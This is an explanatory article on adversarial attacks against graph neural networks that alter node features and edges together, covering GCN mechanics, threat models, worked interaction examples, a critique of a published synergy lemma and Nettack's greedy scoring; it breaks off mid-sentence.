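# Attacks on graph neural networks that change node features and edges together

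## Graph neural networks and the two inputs an attacker can change

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data made up of items, called nodes, and the connections between them, called edges. Companies and researchers use these models to recommend products, flag fraudulent accounts, sort scientific papers by topic and predict how molecules behave. The model takes two inputs, a description of each node and the pattern of the edges. An attacker can cause errors by changing the descriptions, the edges, or both at once. Since 2018, researchers have built and measured such attacks to learn how far these models can be trusted.

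Most testing uses citation networks, especially Cora, Citeseer and PubMed. *A Hybrid Similarity-Aware Graph Neural Network with Transformer for Node Classification* (2025) describes their nodes as research papers, with an edge between two papers when one cites the other. Cora has 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links and a vocabulary of 1,433 words. Each paper's node features are a row of 1,433 numbers, with a 1 for each vocabulary word that occurs in its text and a 0 for each word that doesn't. These rows form the feature matrix $X$. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every paper, and the entry for papers $u$ and $v$ is 1 if an edge joins them and 0 otherwise. An attacker who flips single entries in Cora can therefore choose from about 3.9 million word entries and about 3.7 million pairs of papers.

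The usual task is node classification. Each Cora paper belongs to one of seven classes. The model learns from a few labeled papers and predicts the classes of the rest. In graph classification, the whole graph gets one label. The standard case is a molecule, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, gives the example of predicting whether a molecule stops bacteria from growing.

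### How the model combines words and citations

The graph convolutional network, or GCN, is the model that most attack papers try first. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, wrote its two-layer form as

$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A}XW^{(0)}\right)W^{(1)}\right).$$

It is easiest to read from the inside out. The matrix $\hat{A}$ is a normalised version of the adjacency matrix:

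$$\hat{A}=\tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A+I)\tilde{D}^{-1/2}.$$

Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives every paper an edge to itself, so its own words stay in the calculation. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ holds each paper's number of edges, including the self-edge. If an edge joins papers $i$ and $j$, the corresponding entry of $\hat{A}$ is $1/\sqrt{d_id_j}$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the two papers' edge counts in $\tilde{D}$.

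The product $\hat{A}X$ replaces each paper's word vector with roughly a weighted average of its own words and those of its neighbours. The weight matrix $W^{(0)}$ turns the 1,433 averaged word values into 16 numbers, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ again averages those 16 numbers over the neighbours. $W^{(1)}$ then turns the result into seven class scores, and softmax rescales them into probabilities that sum to one, which form the paper's row of $Z$. Training changes only $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$, in small steps that reduce the error on the labelled papers. Because the network averages twice, a prediction depends on papers up to two links away.

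Node features and edges both carry useful information. Kipf and Welling trained on 20 labelled papers per class and compared the GCN with a multi-layer perceptron, which is the same network without the averaging. On Cora, the perceptron classified 55.1% of test papers correctly using only the papers' words, compared with 81.5% for the GCN.

Averaging also means that a change to one paper alters the predictions for others. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) addressed the then-open question of whether this makes the model more or less robust. A prediction based on several papers might survive the corruption of one, but one corrupted paper might also spoil the predictions for the papers around it.

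### Why a false edge does harm

Averaging over neighbours helps because papers tend to cite papers on their own subject. The tendency of connected nodes to share a class is called homophily. *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (Zhu, Heimann and colleagues, 2020) measures it as the fraction of edges that join nodes of the same class. *NESS* (2023) lists this fraction as 0.81 for Cora, while edges drawn at random between seven classes of equal size would give about 0.14.

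| Dataset | Papers | Citation links | Classes | Features per paper | Homophily ratio | Accuracy, words only | Accuracy, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 1,433 | 0.81 | 55.1% | 81.5% |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 3,703 | 0.74 | 46.5% | 70.3% |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 500 | 0.80 | 71.4% | 79.0% |

If a model takes the plain mean of a paper and its three neighbours, all of the same class, each paper's words make up a quarter of the average. If an attacker then adds an edge to a paper from another field, the foreign words make up a fifth of the average, and each genuine paper's share also falls to a fifth. The second layer adds to the damage. The three true neighbours still pass on clean averages, but the target's own average already contains foreign words, and the false neighbour passes on an average drawn mostly from the other field. Papers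 in Cora have about four neighbours on average, so one false edge is a large share of the evidence.

A GCN can do far worse than a model that ignores edges when most neighbours have different labels. Zhu and colleagues tested this on synthetic graphs with adjustable homophily. The GCN classified 84.5% of nodes correctly at a homophily ratio of 0.7, but only 37.1% at 0.1. A perceptron that ignored the edges scored between 71% and 75% on both. The GCN did this badly even though the graphs had not been attacked and it could learn from the low-homophily data during training.

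Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021) proved a theorem linking homophily to attacks in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* They analysed a two-layer network without ReLU, on an idealised graph where every node has the same number of edges and each node's features are its class label blurred by uniform noise. If the graph is homophilous, a single edge change hurts the target only when it adds a link to a different class or removes a link within the class, and changes to the target's own edges have more effect than changes further away. The converse does not hold, because many edges between classes do no harm. On graphs with very low homophily the rule can reverse, so that links between well-connected nodes of the same class do the damage.

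As a remedy, the same paper proposes processing a node's own features separately from the average over its neighbours. False edges then can't affect the node's own features at the first layer, so the model keeps some uncorrupted evidence. This is a sensible defence against an attacker who changes only edges, but one who can also change the features can corrupt that evidence too.

### What an attacker may change, when, and with what knowledge

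Fraud detection is the clearest case where someone has a motive to change both node features and edges. Bahi describes fraudsters who copy the features of legitimate accounts and also connect to those accounts to hide. Zügner and colleagues describe a less direct scheme, in which a fraudster hijacks some accounts and manipulates them to change the prediction for another account that the fraudster doesn't control. Recommendation systems raise similar worries, because false profiles and false connections can both affect what other people see. Citation networks matter mostly as a public test bed. Bahi notes that researchers now consider them too small to tell good models apart, which is a reason to give little weight to small differences in accuracy on them.

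Much of the vocabulary comes from Zügner and colleagues, who developed the Nettack attack. A feature attack changes only $X$, while a structure attack changes only $A$, by adding or removing edges. Both are single-channel attacks. A joint attack may change both matrices. A node injection attack leaves the existing data unchanged and inserts new nodes, with features and edges chosen by the attacker.

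In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input graph after the model has been trained, so the model's weights stay fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the graph first, and the model then trains on the altered version. Zügner and colleagues argue that poisoning is the more realistic threat in node classification, because the nodes to be classified are usually already part of the graph during training. Poisoning attacks are also harder to compute, because each candidate change leads to a different trained model.

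In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to change the prediction for one or a few chosen nodes. In a global attack, which many papers call untargeted, the attacker tries to lower accuracy across the graph. A direct targeted attack edits the target's own features or edges, while an influencer attack edits those of other nodes to change the target's prediction.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, the data and the labels. An attacker without the weights can train a surrogate model, compute the changes on it, and hope that they also work on the real target. This setting is often called grey-box. A black-box attacker has the input data and at most the model's predictions. Papers use these terms loosely, and "black-box" in particular covers quite different amounts of access.

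Finally there is the budget, the limit on how much the attacker may change. Write $X'$ and $A'$ for the altered matrices. Zügner and colleagues require that

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i}|X_{ui}-X'_{ui}|+\sum_{u<v}|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}|\le\Delta.$$

The first sum counts changed words and the second counts changed edges, each pair of nodes once. The two sums share one budget, so with $\Delta=5$ the attacker might flip two words and three edges, and a word counts as much as an edge. Under separate budgets, each sum has its own limit. A joint attacker with five words and five edges can then make twice as many changes as an attacker limited to five of one kind, so a bigger drop in accuracy may be due entirely to the extra changes rather than to combining the two kinds.

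### A feature attack on one per cent of the nodes

Some attacks change only node features. Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, studied this case with social networks in mind, where an attacker may run a few bot accounts but can hardly take over a celebrity's. Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, kept the setting and gave it a firmer theoretical basis. They describe a global evasion attack with no access to the model's weights or predictions. The attacker may alter 1% of the nodes, which is 27 papers in Cora, and in the main test cannot alter the best-connected 10% of nodes.

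The attack first picks a set of nodes, then adds the same vector $\epsilon$ to the features of each one. On a real system, the attacker would design $\epsilon$ from knowledge of the subject. Ma, Deng and Mei give the example of someone who hacks a handful of social-media accounts and edits the users' demographic details so that more people see certain political content. The features in the citation datasets have no known meaning, so the researchers trained 20 GCNs of their own to find the 2% of features that matter most and the direction in which to change them. These GCNs were separate from the models under attack, but training them required labelled papers from the same dataset.

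Picking the nodes is the interesting part. Under a simplifying assumption about ReLU, the authors show that node $j$ gets the wrong class once

$$\sum_{i\in S}B_{ji}>\theta_j.$$

Here $S$ is the set of altered nodes, and $B_{ji}$ is the probability that a random walk along the edges from $j$, with one step per model layer, ends at $i$, which measures how much of $i$'s features reaches $j$. The threshold $\theta_j$ is the lead of the correct class over its rival, divided by how strongly $\epsilon$ shifts the prediction toward the rival. The condition has the same form as a classic model of how rumours or fashions spread, in which a person joins in once others have exerted enough influence. Finding the best starting set in that model is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. But if the thresholds follow certain simple distributions, the expected gain from adding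 a node shrinks as the set grows. A greedy method, which repeatedly adds the node with the largest expected gain, is then guaranteed to come reasonably close to the best expected result.

On Cora, the attack cut the GCN's accuracy from 85.5% to 68.8%. Applying the same $\epsilon$ to randomly chosen nodes lowered it only to 77.6%, so about half of the drop came from the choice of nodes. The accuracy of a graph attention network, a variant that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, fell from 87.7% to 55.9%. The GCN's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 60.5% on Citeseer and from 85.7% to 67.5% on PubMed.

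These are large drops for changing 1% of the nodes, but the changes to those nodes are large too. Each selected feature moves by 10, and because a feature in this data records whether a word is present, no real paper could have such a value. When the authors reran the attack under the 2020 conditions, with a shift of 1, the GCN's accuracy on Cora fell only to 77.9%. Ma, Ding and Mei found that, for a simpler way of choosing nodes, the model's loss kept rising almost in proportion to the size of the shift, while accuracy soon stopped falling. Much of the added loss comes from papers that the model already misclassifies. *GAIM* (2024) continues this line of work, again altering the features of a limited number of nodes at test time.

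A feature attacker can't change $B$, which depends only on the edges. A two-layer GCN with fixed weights passes features along at most two links, so a paper three links away from each of the 27 papers would keep its prediction whatever the attacker wrote into them. A structure attacker can link any two papers, but can only bring in word vectors that some paper already has. An attacker who can change both features and edges can give a paper harmful features and connect it to the target. The interaction term is whatever effect this has beyond the sum of the effects of the two separate changes.

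### Harder to withstand, or harder to compute

Papers sometimes call joint attacks "harder", which can mean either that the model loses more accuracy or that the attacker has more trouble finding good changes. The second meaning implies less measured damage, not more.

If edge and feature changes share one budget, every attack within that budget that changes only edges or only features is also a permitted joint attack. The best joint attack is therefore at least as damaging as the best attack that changes only one of the two.

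Letting an attacker change words as well as edges makes the best attack harder to find. On Cora, it roughly doubles the number of possible single changes, from 3.7 million to 7.5 million, and increases the number of possible sets of ten changes more than a thousandfold. Most attacks on image classifiers use gradients, but these work poorly here because, as Zügner and colleagues point out, an edge or a word is either present or absent and can't change by a small amount. A greedy attacker who scores one change at a time doesn't have to search all the possible sets, and scores only about twice as many changes at each step as with edges alone. But a greedy search misses some good combinations. Changing a word in a paper too far from the target has no effect until the right edge exists, so the change scores zero and the search passes over it.

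So a joint attack can be stronger in principle but perform worse in an experiment because the search missed the most effective combinations of changes.

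## Why changing features and edges together can do more than either alone

The combinations that a greedy search can miss exist because a graph neural network multiplies its two inputs together. One layer without ReLU is enough to show how. Write it as

$$Z=SXW,$$

where $S$ is the averaging matrix. Its entry $S_{vu}$ is the weight of node $u$'s features in node $v$'s average, and in a GCN $S$ is the matrix $\hat{A}$. The trained weights $W$ turn the averaged features into class scores, and in an evasion attack they stay fixed. The attacker's edge changes turn $S$ into $S+\Delta S$, and the feature changes turn $X$ into $X+\Delta X$. Multiplying out and subtracting the original scores leaves

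$$\Delta Z=\underbrace{\Delta S\,X\,W}_{\text{edges}}+\underbrace{S\,\Delta X\,W}_{\text{features}}+\underbrace{\Delta S\,\Delta X\,W}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

The edge part is the effect that the edge changes would have had with the original features, and the feature part is the effect that the feature changes would have had on the original graph. The remainder is the interaction term. For a target node $v$, it equals $\sum_u \Delta S_{vu}\,\Delta X_u W$, where $\Delta S_{vu}$ is the change in node $u$'s weight in $v$'s average and $\Delta X_u$ is the change in $u$'s features. A node therefore contributes to this term only if the attacker changed both.

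An attacker can change a node's weight in the target's average without changing that node's edges. A new edge at the target adds a node to that average, which lowers the weight of every old neighbour. If the attacker has also put harmful features into one of those neighbours, the new edge dilutes them, and the interaction term reduces the attack's effect.

The same algebra covers the surrogate model on which Zügner and colleagues compute their attacks, a two-layer GCN without ReLU. There $S$ is $\hat{A}^2$, so an edge between two other nodes can also change the weights in the target's score. With ReLU between the layers, the three-part sum is no longer exact. Anyone who can run the model can still measure the interaction, though, by taking the target's score $f$ four times:

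$$I=f(A',X')-f(A',X)-f(A,X')+f(A,X).$$

In a poisoning attack, the model retrains on the altered data, so $W$ also changes, and the change in $SXW$ expands into seven terms instead of three.

### Two small graphs

Suppose each node has a single number as its feature. The model scores a node by taking the plain mean of its feature and its neighbours' features, and assigns the node to class A if the score is positive. In the first graph, the target, its two neighbours and a fourth node, $u$, all have the value 1, and $u$ has no edge to the other three. The target's score is 1.

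If the attacker connects $u$ to the target, the score is the mean of four ones, which is still 1. If the attacker changes $u$ to −4 without connecting it, the score also stays at 1, because $u$ is not included in the mean. With both changes, the score is $(1+1+1-4)/4=-0.25$, and the target is no longer classified as A. Since neither change alone affects the score, the whole drop of 1.25 comes from their interaction.

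In the second graph, the target has the value −1 and its only neighbour has the value 4, which gives a score of 1.5. Changing the neighbour's value to −4 lowers the score to −2.5. Deleting the edge instead leaves the target with only its own value, so the score is −1. Doing both also gives −1, since the neighbour's features no longer reach the target. The attacker therefore does better by changing only the neighbour's value.

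| | First graph | Second graph |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the attack | 1 | 1.5 |
| Score after the edge change only | 1 | −1 |
| Score after the feature change only | 1 | −2.5 |
| Score after both | −0.25 | −1 |
| Sum of the two separate effects | 0 | −6.5 |
| Actual effect of both | −1.25 | −2.5 |
| Interaction term | −1.25 | +4 |

The result in the first graph depends on which nodes the attacker controls. Zügner and colleagues allow feature changes only at controlled nodes, and edge changes only where the attacker controls at least one end. An attacker who controls only $u$ needs both changes to flip the target. But an attacker who also controls a neighbour of the target can change that neighbour to −4, which makes the score $(1+1-4)/3\approx-0.67$. This attack is stronger and uses one fewer change.

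Changing edges alone would also be enough if the graph already contained a node with the value −4. On Cora, an attacker who changes only edges can connect a paper to papers from six other classes, and will rarely lack harmful ones to choose from. Being able to change features as well should matter most when no existing node is harmful enough, or when the attacker can only add edges from a few nodes of their own.

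Dilution also occurs in the first graph. If the attacker changes one neighbour to −4, the score is −0.67. Then connecting the unaltered $u$, which still has the value 1, weakens the attack by raising the score to −0.25.

These effects are on scores, but accuracy depends only on which side of the class boundary a score falls. If the boundary is at 0, a target has a score of 1, and an edge change and a feature change each subtract 0.6, then either change alone leaves the class as it was. Both together flip it, even though the interaction term is zero. Two edge changes that each subtract 0.6 would also flip it. A joint attack that causes errors where smaller attacks on edges or features alone caused none therefore does not by itself show interaction.

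Changing features can also have the same effect as changing edges. In the second graph, changing the neighbour from 4 to −1 gives the target a score of −1, exactly as deleting the edge does. *Toward Enhanced Robustness in Unsupervised Graph Representation Learning* (2022) includes a theorem that feature changes can behave like structure changes in linear graph networks. Its method alters edges at random, then looks for feature changes on the original graph that bring the model's output as close as possible to its output on the altered graph. The paper concludes that training a model against feature changes alone is enough to prepare it for edge changes. That is plausible when the feature changes can be of any size. The equivalence is less useful to an attacker who can change only a limited number of words, since imitating one deleted edge can mean offsetting every word that the edge carried.

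### What a larger choice guarantees

However feature and edge changes interact, a joint attacker can avoid bad combinations. If the attacker may make all the changes to edges or all to features, the joint attacks include every structure attack and every feature attack, so the best joint attack is at least as strong as the best of those. This doesn't mean it is ever stronger. In the second graph it isn't, because the best attack changes only the neighbour's value. The argument doesn't depend on any fact about neural networks, so it holds even for a model that ignores edges, where being able to change them doesn't help the attacker.

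The budget condition is easy to break in practice. An attacker limited to five edge changes and five word changes may do less damage than one allowed ten edge changes. The opposite problem arises when researchers add one attack to another. In *Adversarial Attack on Hierarchical Graph Pooling Neural Networks* (2020), the combined attack did the most damage on two datasets, but it made feature changes in addition to the edge changes, so some gain was likely even without any interaction between them.

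There is a further gap between the best attack and the attack that somebody actually finds. Zügner and colleagues call the exact problem intractable even for their linear surrogate, and score one change at a time while holding the other input fixed. For feature $i$ of node $u$, the score depends on the gradient

$$\Upsilon_{ui}=[\hat{A}^2]_{v_0u}\,(W_{ic}-W_{ic_{\text{old}}}),$$

where $v_0$ is the target, $c_{\text{old}}$ its current class and $c$ the strongest rival class. The bracket on the right measures how much the word favours the rival. The factor in front of it is $u$'s weight in the target's score, which is zero for a node out of reach.

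In the first worked graph, neither change alone moves the target's score, so a search that ranks single changes has no basis for picking either. It would find the combination only if adding the edge helped the attack by itself, after which $u$'s features would affect the target's score. A greedy joint attack can therefore do worse than a greedy structure attack, as happened in one test in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019).

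Turning yes-or-no edges into continuous strengths doesn't fully solve this. Give the edge to $u$ a strength $p$ between 0 and 1, and call $u$'s value $x$. The target's score is then

$$f(p,x)=\frac{3+px}{3+p},\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial p}=\frac{3(x-1)}{(3+p)^2},\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}=\frac{p}{3+p}.$$

At the start, $p=0$ and $x=1$, so both derivatives are zero. Only the mixed second derivative, which describes how the two changes act together, is nonzero, at $1/3$. A method that follows the gradient from exactly this point never moves, whether it updates the edge and the feature in turn or both at once. A small change to either one is enough to start it moving. When $p$ is slightly above zero, the attacker gains by lowering $x$, and when $x$ is below 1, the attacker gains by raising $p$.

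Researchers still treat the choice between alternating and joint updates as an open question in at least one practical setting, the detection of money laundering. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) attack detection models by redirecting transactions to other accounts, leaving each transaction's amount and time unchanged. Those attributes belong to edges rather than nodes, but the problem is the same. For future work, they propose comparing changes to the connections, changes to the attributes, and both, partly to learn whether the combination is any stronger. They also suggest comparing alternating updates with joint ones.

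### The synergy lemma in GraphTextack

Ma, Trivedi and Koutra (2026), in *GRAPHTEXTACK*, make a stronger claim than the inclusion argument allows. Their attack adds new nodes with chosen text and edges, and an appendix to the paper argues that joint attacks in general do strictly more damage than single-channel ones. Let $d_E$ and $d_X$ be the sizes of the edge change and the feature change. For small changes, their "synergy" lemma puts the loss of accuracy at

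$$\Delta_{\text{acc}}\approx L_E\,d_E+L_X\,d_X+\gamma\,d_E\,d_X.$$

$L_E$ and $L_X$ are Lipschitz constants, and each limits how much the model's output can change per unit of change in one input. The coefficient $\gamma$ represents the interaction, and $\gamma > 0$ is an assumption of the lemma.

The conclusion depends mostly on that assumption. In the second worked graph, the interaction helps the defender, and the lemma doesn't imply that such cases are rare. The true interaction term, $\Delta S\,\Delta X\,W$, depends on which edges and features the attacker picks. The same attacker can produce either a harmful or a protective interaction on the same graph, so a single positive $\gamma$ can't describe every case.

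The lemma also treats an upper bound as an estimate. In the proof, the formula gives an approximate upper limit on how far the model's outputs move, but in the lemma it approximately equals the lost accuracy. Neither change is justified. Connecting $u$ in the first worked graph is an edge change of positive size, yet it has no effect on the target. Outputs can also move a long way without causing errors, for instance if the model becomes more certain of the right class. Joint attacks may therefore have a higher upper bound and still do less damage.

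The proof also compares a structure attack and a feature attack with a joint attack that makes both sets of changes, so the joint attack changes more than either one alone. Under the formula, the joint attack is stronger even when $\gamma$ is zero, because $L_Ed_E+L_Xd_X$ is larger than either of its terms.

Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, also derive a bound for simultaneous changes, and they use it only as a bound. They get from the original input to the attacked one in two steps, altering the features on the old graph and then altering the edges with the new features already in place:

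$$\|f(A,X)-f(A',X')\|\le\|f(A,X)-f(A,X')\|+\|f(A,X')-f(A',X')\|.$$

Their final bound is a sum with no separate interaction term. The edge step still contains the interaction, $\Delta S\,\Delta X\,W$, because in the linear layer $\Delta S\,X'W=\Delta S\,XW+\Delta S\,\Delta X\,W$. But they assume that features have a maximum size, so they can bound the edge step whatever features the attacker chooses. This gives a defender an upper limit on the change, but it doesn't show that any attack reaches that limit or that a joint attack causes more change than a structure attack.

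### When splitting a budget pays

Ma, Trivedi and Koutra add a corollary that joint attacks do more damage than single-channel attacks "under any fixed total perturbation budget". This comparison is fairer because the joint attacker's total budget is no larger than the others'. But the corollary doesn't follow from their formula, even if $\gamma$ is positive and we treat the bound as an exact prediction.

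Call the total budget $B$, and suppose that edges are the more damaging input, so that $L_E\ge L_X$. An attacker who spends $e$ on edges and the remaining $B-e$ on features does damage

$$D(e)=L_E\,e+L_X(B-e)+\gamma\,e(B-e).$$

Spending everything on edges gives $L_EB$. Subtracting this and collecting terms gives the gain from splitting:

$$D(e)-L_EB=(B-e)\left[\gamma e-(L_E-L_X)\right].$$

Since $e$ is always less than $B$ in a split, the square bracket can be positive only if

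$$\gamma B>L_E-L_X.$$

So splitting the budget is better than using it all on one kind of change only when the interaction coefficient times the budget exceeds the difference between the two sensitivities. The best amount to allocate to edges is then $B/2+(L_E-L_X)/(2\gamma)$. Otherwise, each unit moved from edges to features weakens the attack by more than the interaction strengthens it.

If the sensitivities are 2 for edges and 1 for features, and $\gamma=0.1$, the condition requires a budget above 10. With a budget of 5, changing only edges does 10 units of damage, while using four units on edges and one on features does $8+1+0.4=9.4$. With a budget of 20, changing only edges does 40, while using 15 units on edges and 5 on features does $30+5+7.5=42.5$.

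| Total budget | Everything on edges | Everything on features | A split | Damage from the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 4 edges, 1 feature | 9.4 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 9 edges, 1 feature | 19.9 |
| 20 | 40 | 20 | 15 edges, 5 features | 42.5 |
| 40 | 80 | 40 | 25 edges, 15 features | 102.5 |

The splits for 20 and 40 are the best available. For 5 and 10 the best choice is to spend nothing on features.

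The corollary is weakest for small budgets, where the approximation behind it is supposed to be most accurate. Halving the budget halves the two single-input terms but cuts the interaction term to a quarter. So when the budget is small enough, using it all on the more damaging input works better than splitting it between features and edges, unless the two sensitivities are exactly equal. Under the formula, splitting works better when the budget is large, but the lemma covers only small changes, so the formula may not hold there.

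A single total also needs a weight for each kind of change. Zügner and colleagues count a changed word the same as a changed edge in their shared budget. Abbahaddou and colleagues measure the size of a joint attack as $\alpha\|A-A'\|+\beta\|X-X'\|$, where the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$ sets how much an edge change counts relative to a feature change. This ratio can determine which attack does the most damage. If the sensitivities from the example stay the same but each edge change uses two units of the budget and each feature change uses one, edges and features do the same damage per unit, and splitting the budget does more damage than using it all on either one, whatever its size. With 8 units, an attacker can change four edges or eight features, and either does damage of 8. Changing two edges and four features also uses 8 units but does $4+4+0.8=8.8$. If each edge change used one unit,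 as before, the attacker would do the most damage by using all 8 units on edges.

Another calculation in the GraphTextack appendix gives a better account of why the two choices belong together when an attacker adds nodes. If the model takes plain means over neighbours, a new node $v'$ connected to an existing node $v$ changes $v$'s average by exactly

$$\frac{x_{v'}-\bar{x}_v}{\deg(v)+1},$$

where $x_{v'}$ is the new node's feature vector, $\bar{x}_v$ is the old average over $v$'s neighbours and $\deg(v)$ is the number of those neighbours. The numerator depends on the features that the attacker writes, and the denominator on where the attacker places the edge. A new node whose features match the average has no effect on it, and neither does a new node without an edge to $v$. The formula also makes well-connected targets hard to move. A gap of 5 shifts the average by 1.25 if the target has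 three neighbours, but by only 0.05 if it has 99.

### How many combinations there are

Features add more to the search when the vocabulary is larger. Zügner and Günnemann count 2,810 papers with 2,879 features each in Cora-ML, a version of Cora with a larger vocabulary. That makes 3,946,645 pairs of papers and 8,089,990 feature entries, so a joint attacker has about three times as many single changes to choose from as a structure attacker, compared with about twice as many on Cora.

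A brute-force search for combinations like the one in the first worked graph would have to score every pair of one edge and one feature, about 32 trillion pairs in Cora-ML. Most are not worth scoring because the edge and the feature are unrelated. A search designed to find the simplest kind of interaction can consider only edges that join the target directly to the altered paper. That leaves about 8.1 million pairs, which a computer can score without much trouble.

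Longer combinations are another matter. Zügner and Günnemann note that the number of possible attacks with $k$ edge changes on $N$ nodes grows in proportion to $N^{2k}$, which rules out an exhaustive search before features even come in. For attacks that add $r$ new nodes, with $d$ edges each and $F$ possible sets of features, Ma, Trivedi and Koutra count

$$\binom{N}{d}^{r}\times F^{\,r}$$

possibilities. One new node with four edges in Cora-ML has about 2.6 trillion possible sets of neighbours. Allowing it just seven possible sets of features, one per class, raises the total to about 18 trillion.

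## Nettack: choosing between an edge and a feature at every step

Nettack, which Zügner and colleagues published in 2018, avoids scoring the many possible combinations of changes by choosing one change at a time. It scores every permitted change to a single edge or word, makes the best one, then repeats this on the altered graph. The survey *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018) describes Nettack, which modifies both edges and features, as the first attack on node classifiers such as the GCN. Dai and colleagues built another attack at about the same time, but it changes only edges.

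### The target and the nodes the attacker controls

Each attack has one target node, $v_0$, and a set of attacker nodes, $\mathcal{A}$. Every change must involve an attacker node and uses part of the shared budget $\Delta$.

In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node. For influencer attacks, Zügner and colleagues used five randomly chosen neighbours of the target. An influencer can still add or cut its own edge to the target.

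In the first worked graph, the attacker gave a node harmful features and then connected it to the target. A direct attack can't do this because it can't change the new neighbour's words. Edges and words can still interact, but only through the weight of the target's own words in its score. That weight usually falls when the attacker adds an edge and rises when the attacker removes one. An influencer attack can use the stronger combination from the first graph because it can change both the words and the edges of the nodes it controls.

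The attacker wants some rival class $c$ to overtake the target's current class $c_{\text{old}}$ by as much as possible:

$$\max_{(A',X')}\;\max_{c\neq c_{\text{old}}}\;\ln Z^*_{v_0c}-\ln Z^*_{v_0c_{\text{old}}}.$$

Here $Z^*$ holds the predictions of a model trained on the altered graph. To avoid retraining for every candidate attack, Zügner and colleagues train a surrogate once on the clean graph and use it, with its weights fixed, to compute all the changes. They then train the real model on the altered graph.

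### How Nettack scores words and edges

The surrogate is the two-layer GCN without ReLU, $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat{A}^2XW)$. Softmax divides all of a node's class scores by the same total, which cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another. That leaves the surrogate loss

$$\mathcal{L}_s=\max_{c\neq c_{\text{old}}}[\hat{A}^2XW]_{v_0c}-[\hat{A}^2XW]_{v_0c_{\text{old}}}.$$

The loss is negative while the surrogate model scores the current class highest, and positive once another class scores higher. Nettack scores each candidate change by the loss that would result from it. Feature and edge changes are therefore scored in the same unit, so Nettack can compare them directly and choose the one with the higher score.

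Word scores come from the gradient $\Upsilon_{ui}$ introduced earlier. Because the surrogate is linear in $X$, the gradient gives the exact change in the rival's lead from adding or deleting a whole word, whereas for most neural networks it would only approximate the effect of such a large step. Scoring each word takes one multiplication, and adding one word doesn't change the value of another while the edges and the leading rival stay the same. Nettack holds the rival class fixed when it scores words, so if a word pushes a third class into the lead, the true loss is higher than the score.

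Edges take more work because they change $\hat{A}^2$. The product $XW$ stays constant, so only the target's row of $\hat{A}^2$ matters. For two different nodes $u$ and $v$, the entry is

$$[\hat{A}^2]_{uv}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_ud_v}}\left(\frac{a_{uv}}{d_u}+\frac{a_{uv}}{d_v}+\sum_k\frac{a_{uk}a_{kv}}{d_k}\right),$$

where $a_{uv}$ is 1 if an edge joins the two nodes and $d_u$ is $u$'s edge count, including the self-edge. The first two terms are for the direct edge combined with a self-edge at either end. The sum covers the routes through a shared neighbour $k$.

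Flipping the edge between nodes $m$ and $n$ changes only their two edge counts and the terms in which $m$ or $n$ appears. Nettack subtracts the old terms and adds the new ones, so updating an entry takes the same time however large the graph is. Most entries in the row are zero because the surrogate only uses nodes within two edges of the target.

A gradient would be cheaper still, but it's a poor guide for edges. Zügner and colleagues compared the gradient with the actual change in loss for edge flips, and the two often disagreed, sometimes even about whether a flip would help the attacker. The total running time grows in proportion to

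$$\Delta\cdot|\mathcal{A}|\cdot(N\,t+D),$$

where $N$ is the number of nodes, $t$ the size of the target's two-link neighbourhood and $D$ the number of words. At each step, every attacker node has up to $N$ edges to consider, each needing up to $t$ updates, and $D$ words that need one calculation each.

### One greedy step with invented numbers

In this example with invented numbers, a target paper and its three neighbours each have an edge count of 4, including the self-edge. The target's weight in its own score is then $4\times\frac{1}{16}=0.25$. The surrogate scores the correct class 0.60 higher than the next-highest class, so the loss starts at −0.60. The attack is direct, and the four best candidates are as follows:

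| Candidate change | Gain for the attacker | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Add a word that favours the rival by 1.2 | 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Delete a word that favours the current class by 0.8 | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 | −0.40 |
| Add an edge to paper P | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Cut the edge to a neighbour | 0.15 | −0.45 |

Nettack adds the edge to P and scores every candidate change again. If P's and the target's edge counts have both risen from 4 to 5, the target's weight in its own score is now $\frac{1}{25}+\frac{1}{25}+\frac{3}{20}=0.23$, and the word that was worth 0.30 is now worth 0.276. If the best remaining edge is worth 0.25, Nettack still picks the word, and the loss rises to about 0.23. The surrogate picks the wrong class after these two changes, one of each kind, even though adding the edge made the word change slightly less effective.

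Nettack keeps making changes after the target node is misclassified, until it has used up its budget. The extra changes increase the wrong class's lead over the correct one, which presumably makes the error more likely to persist when another model is trained on the graph.

### Two limits meant to keep the changes unnoticed

People can judge by eye whether an altered photograph looks normal, but few could do that with a graph of thousands of nodes. Zügner and colleagues therefore added two tests, and Nettack considers only changes that pass both.

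The test for edges concerns the degree distribution, meaning how many nodes have one neighbour, how many have two, and so on. In many real networks this roughly follows a power law, $p(x)\propto x^{-\alpha}$. Using the set $\mathcal{D}$ of all degrees of at least $d_{\min}$, the exponent is approximately

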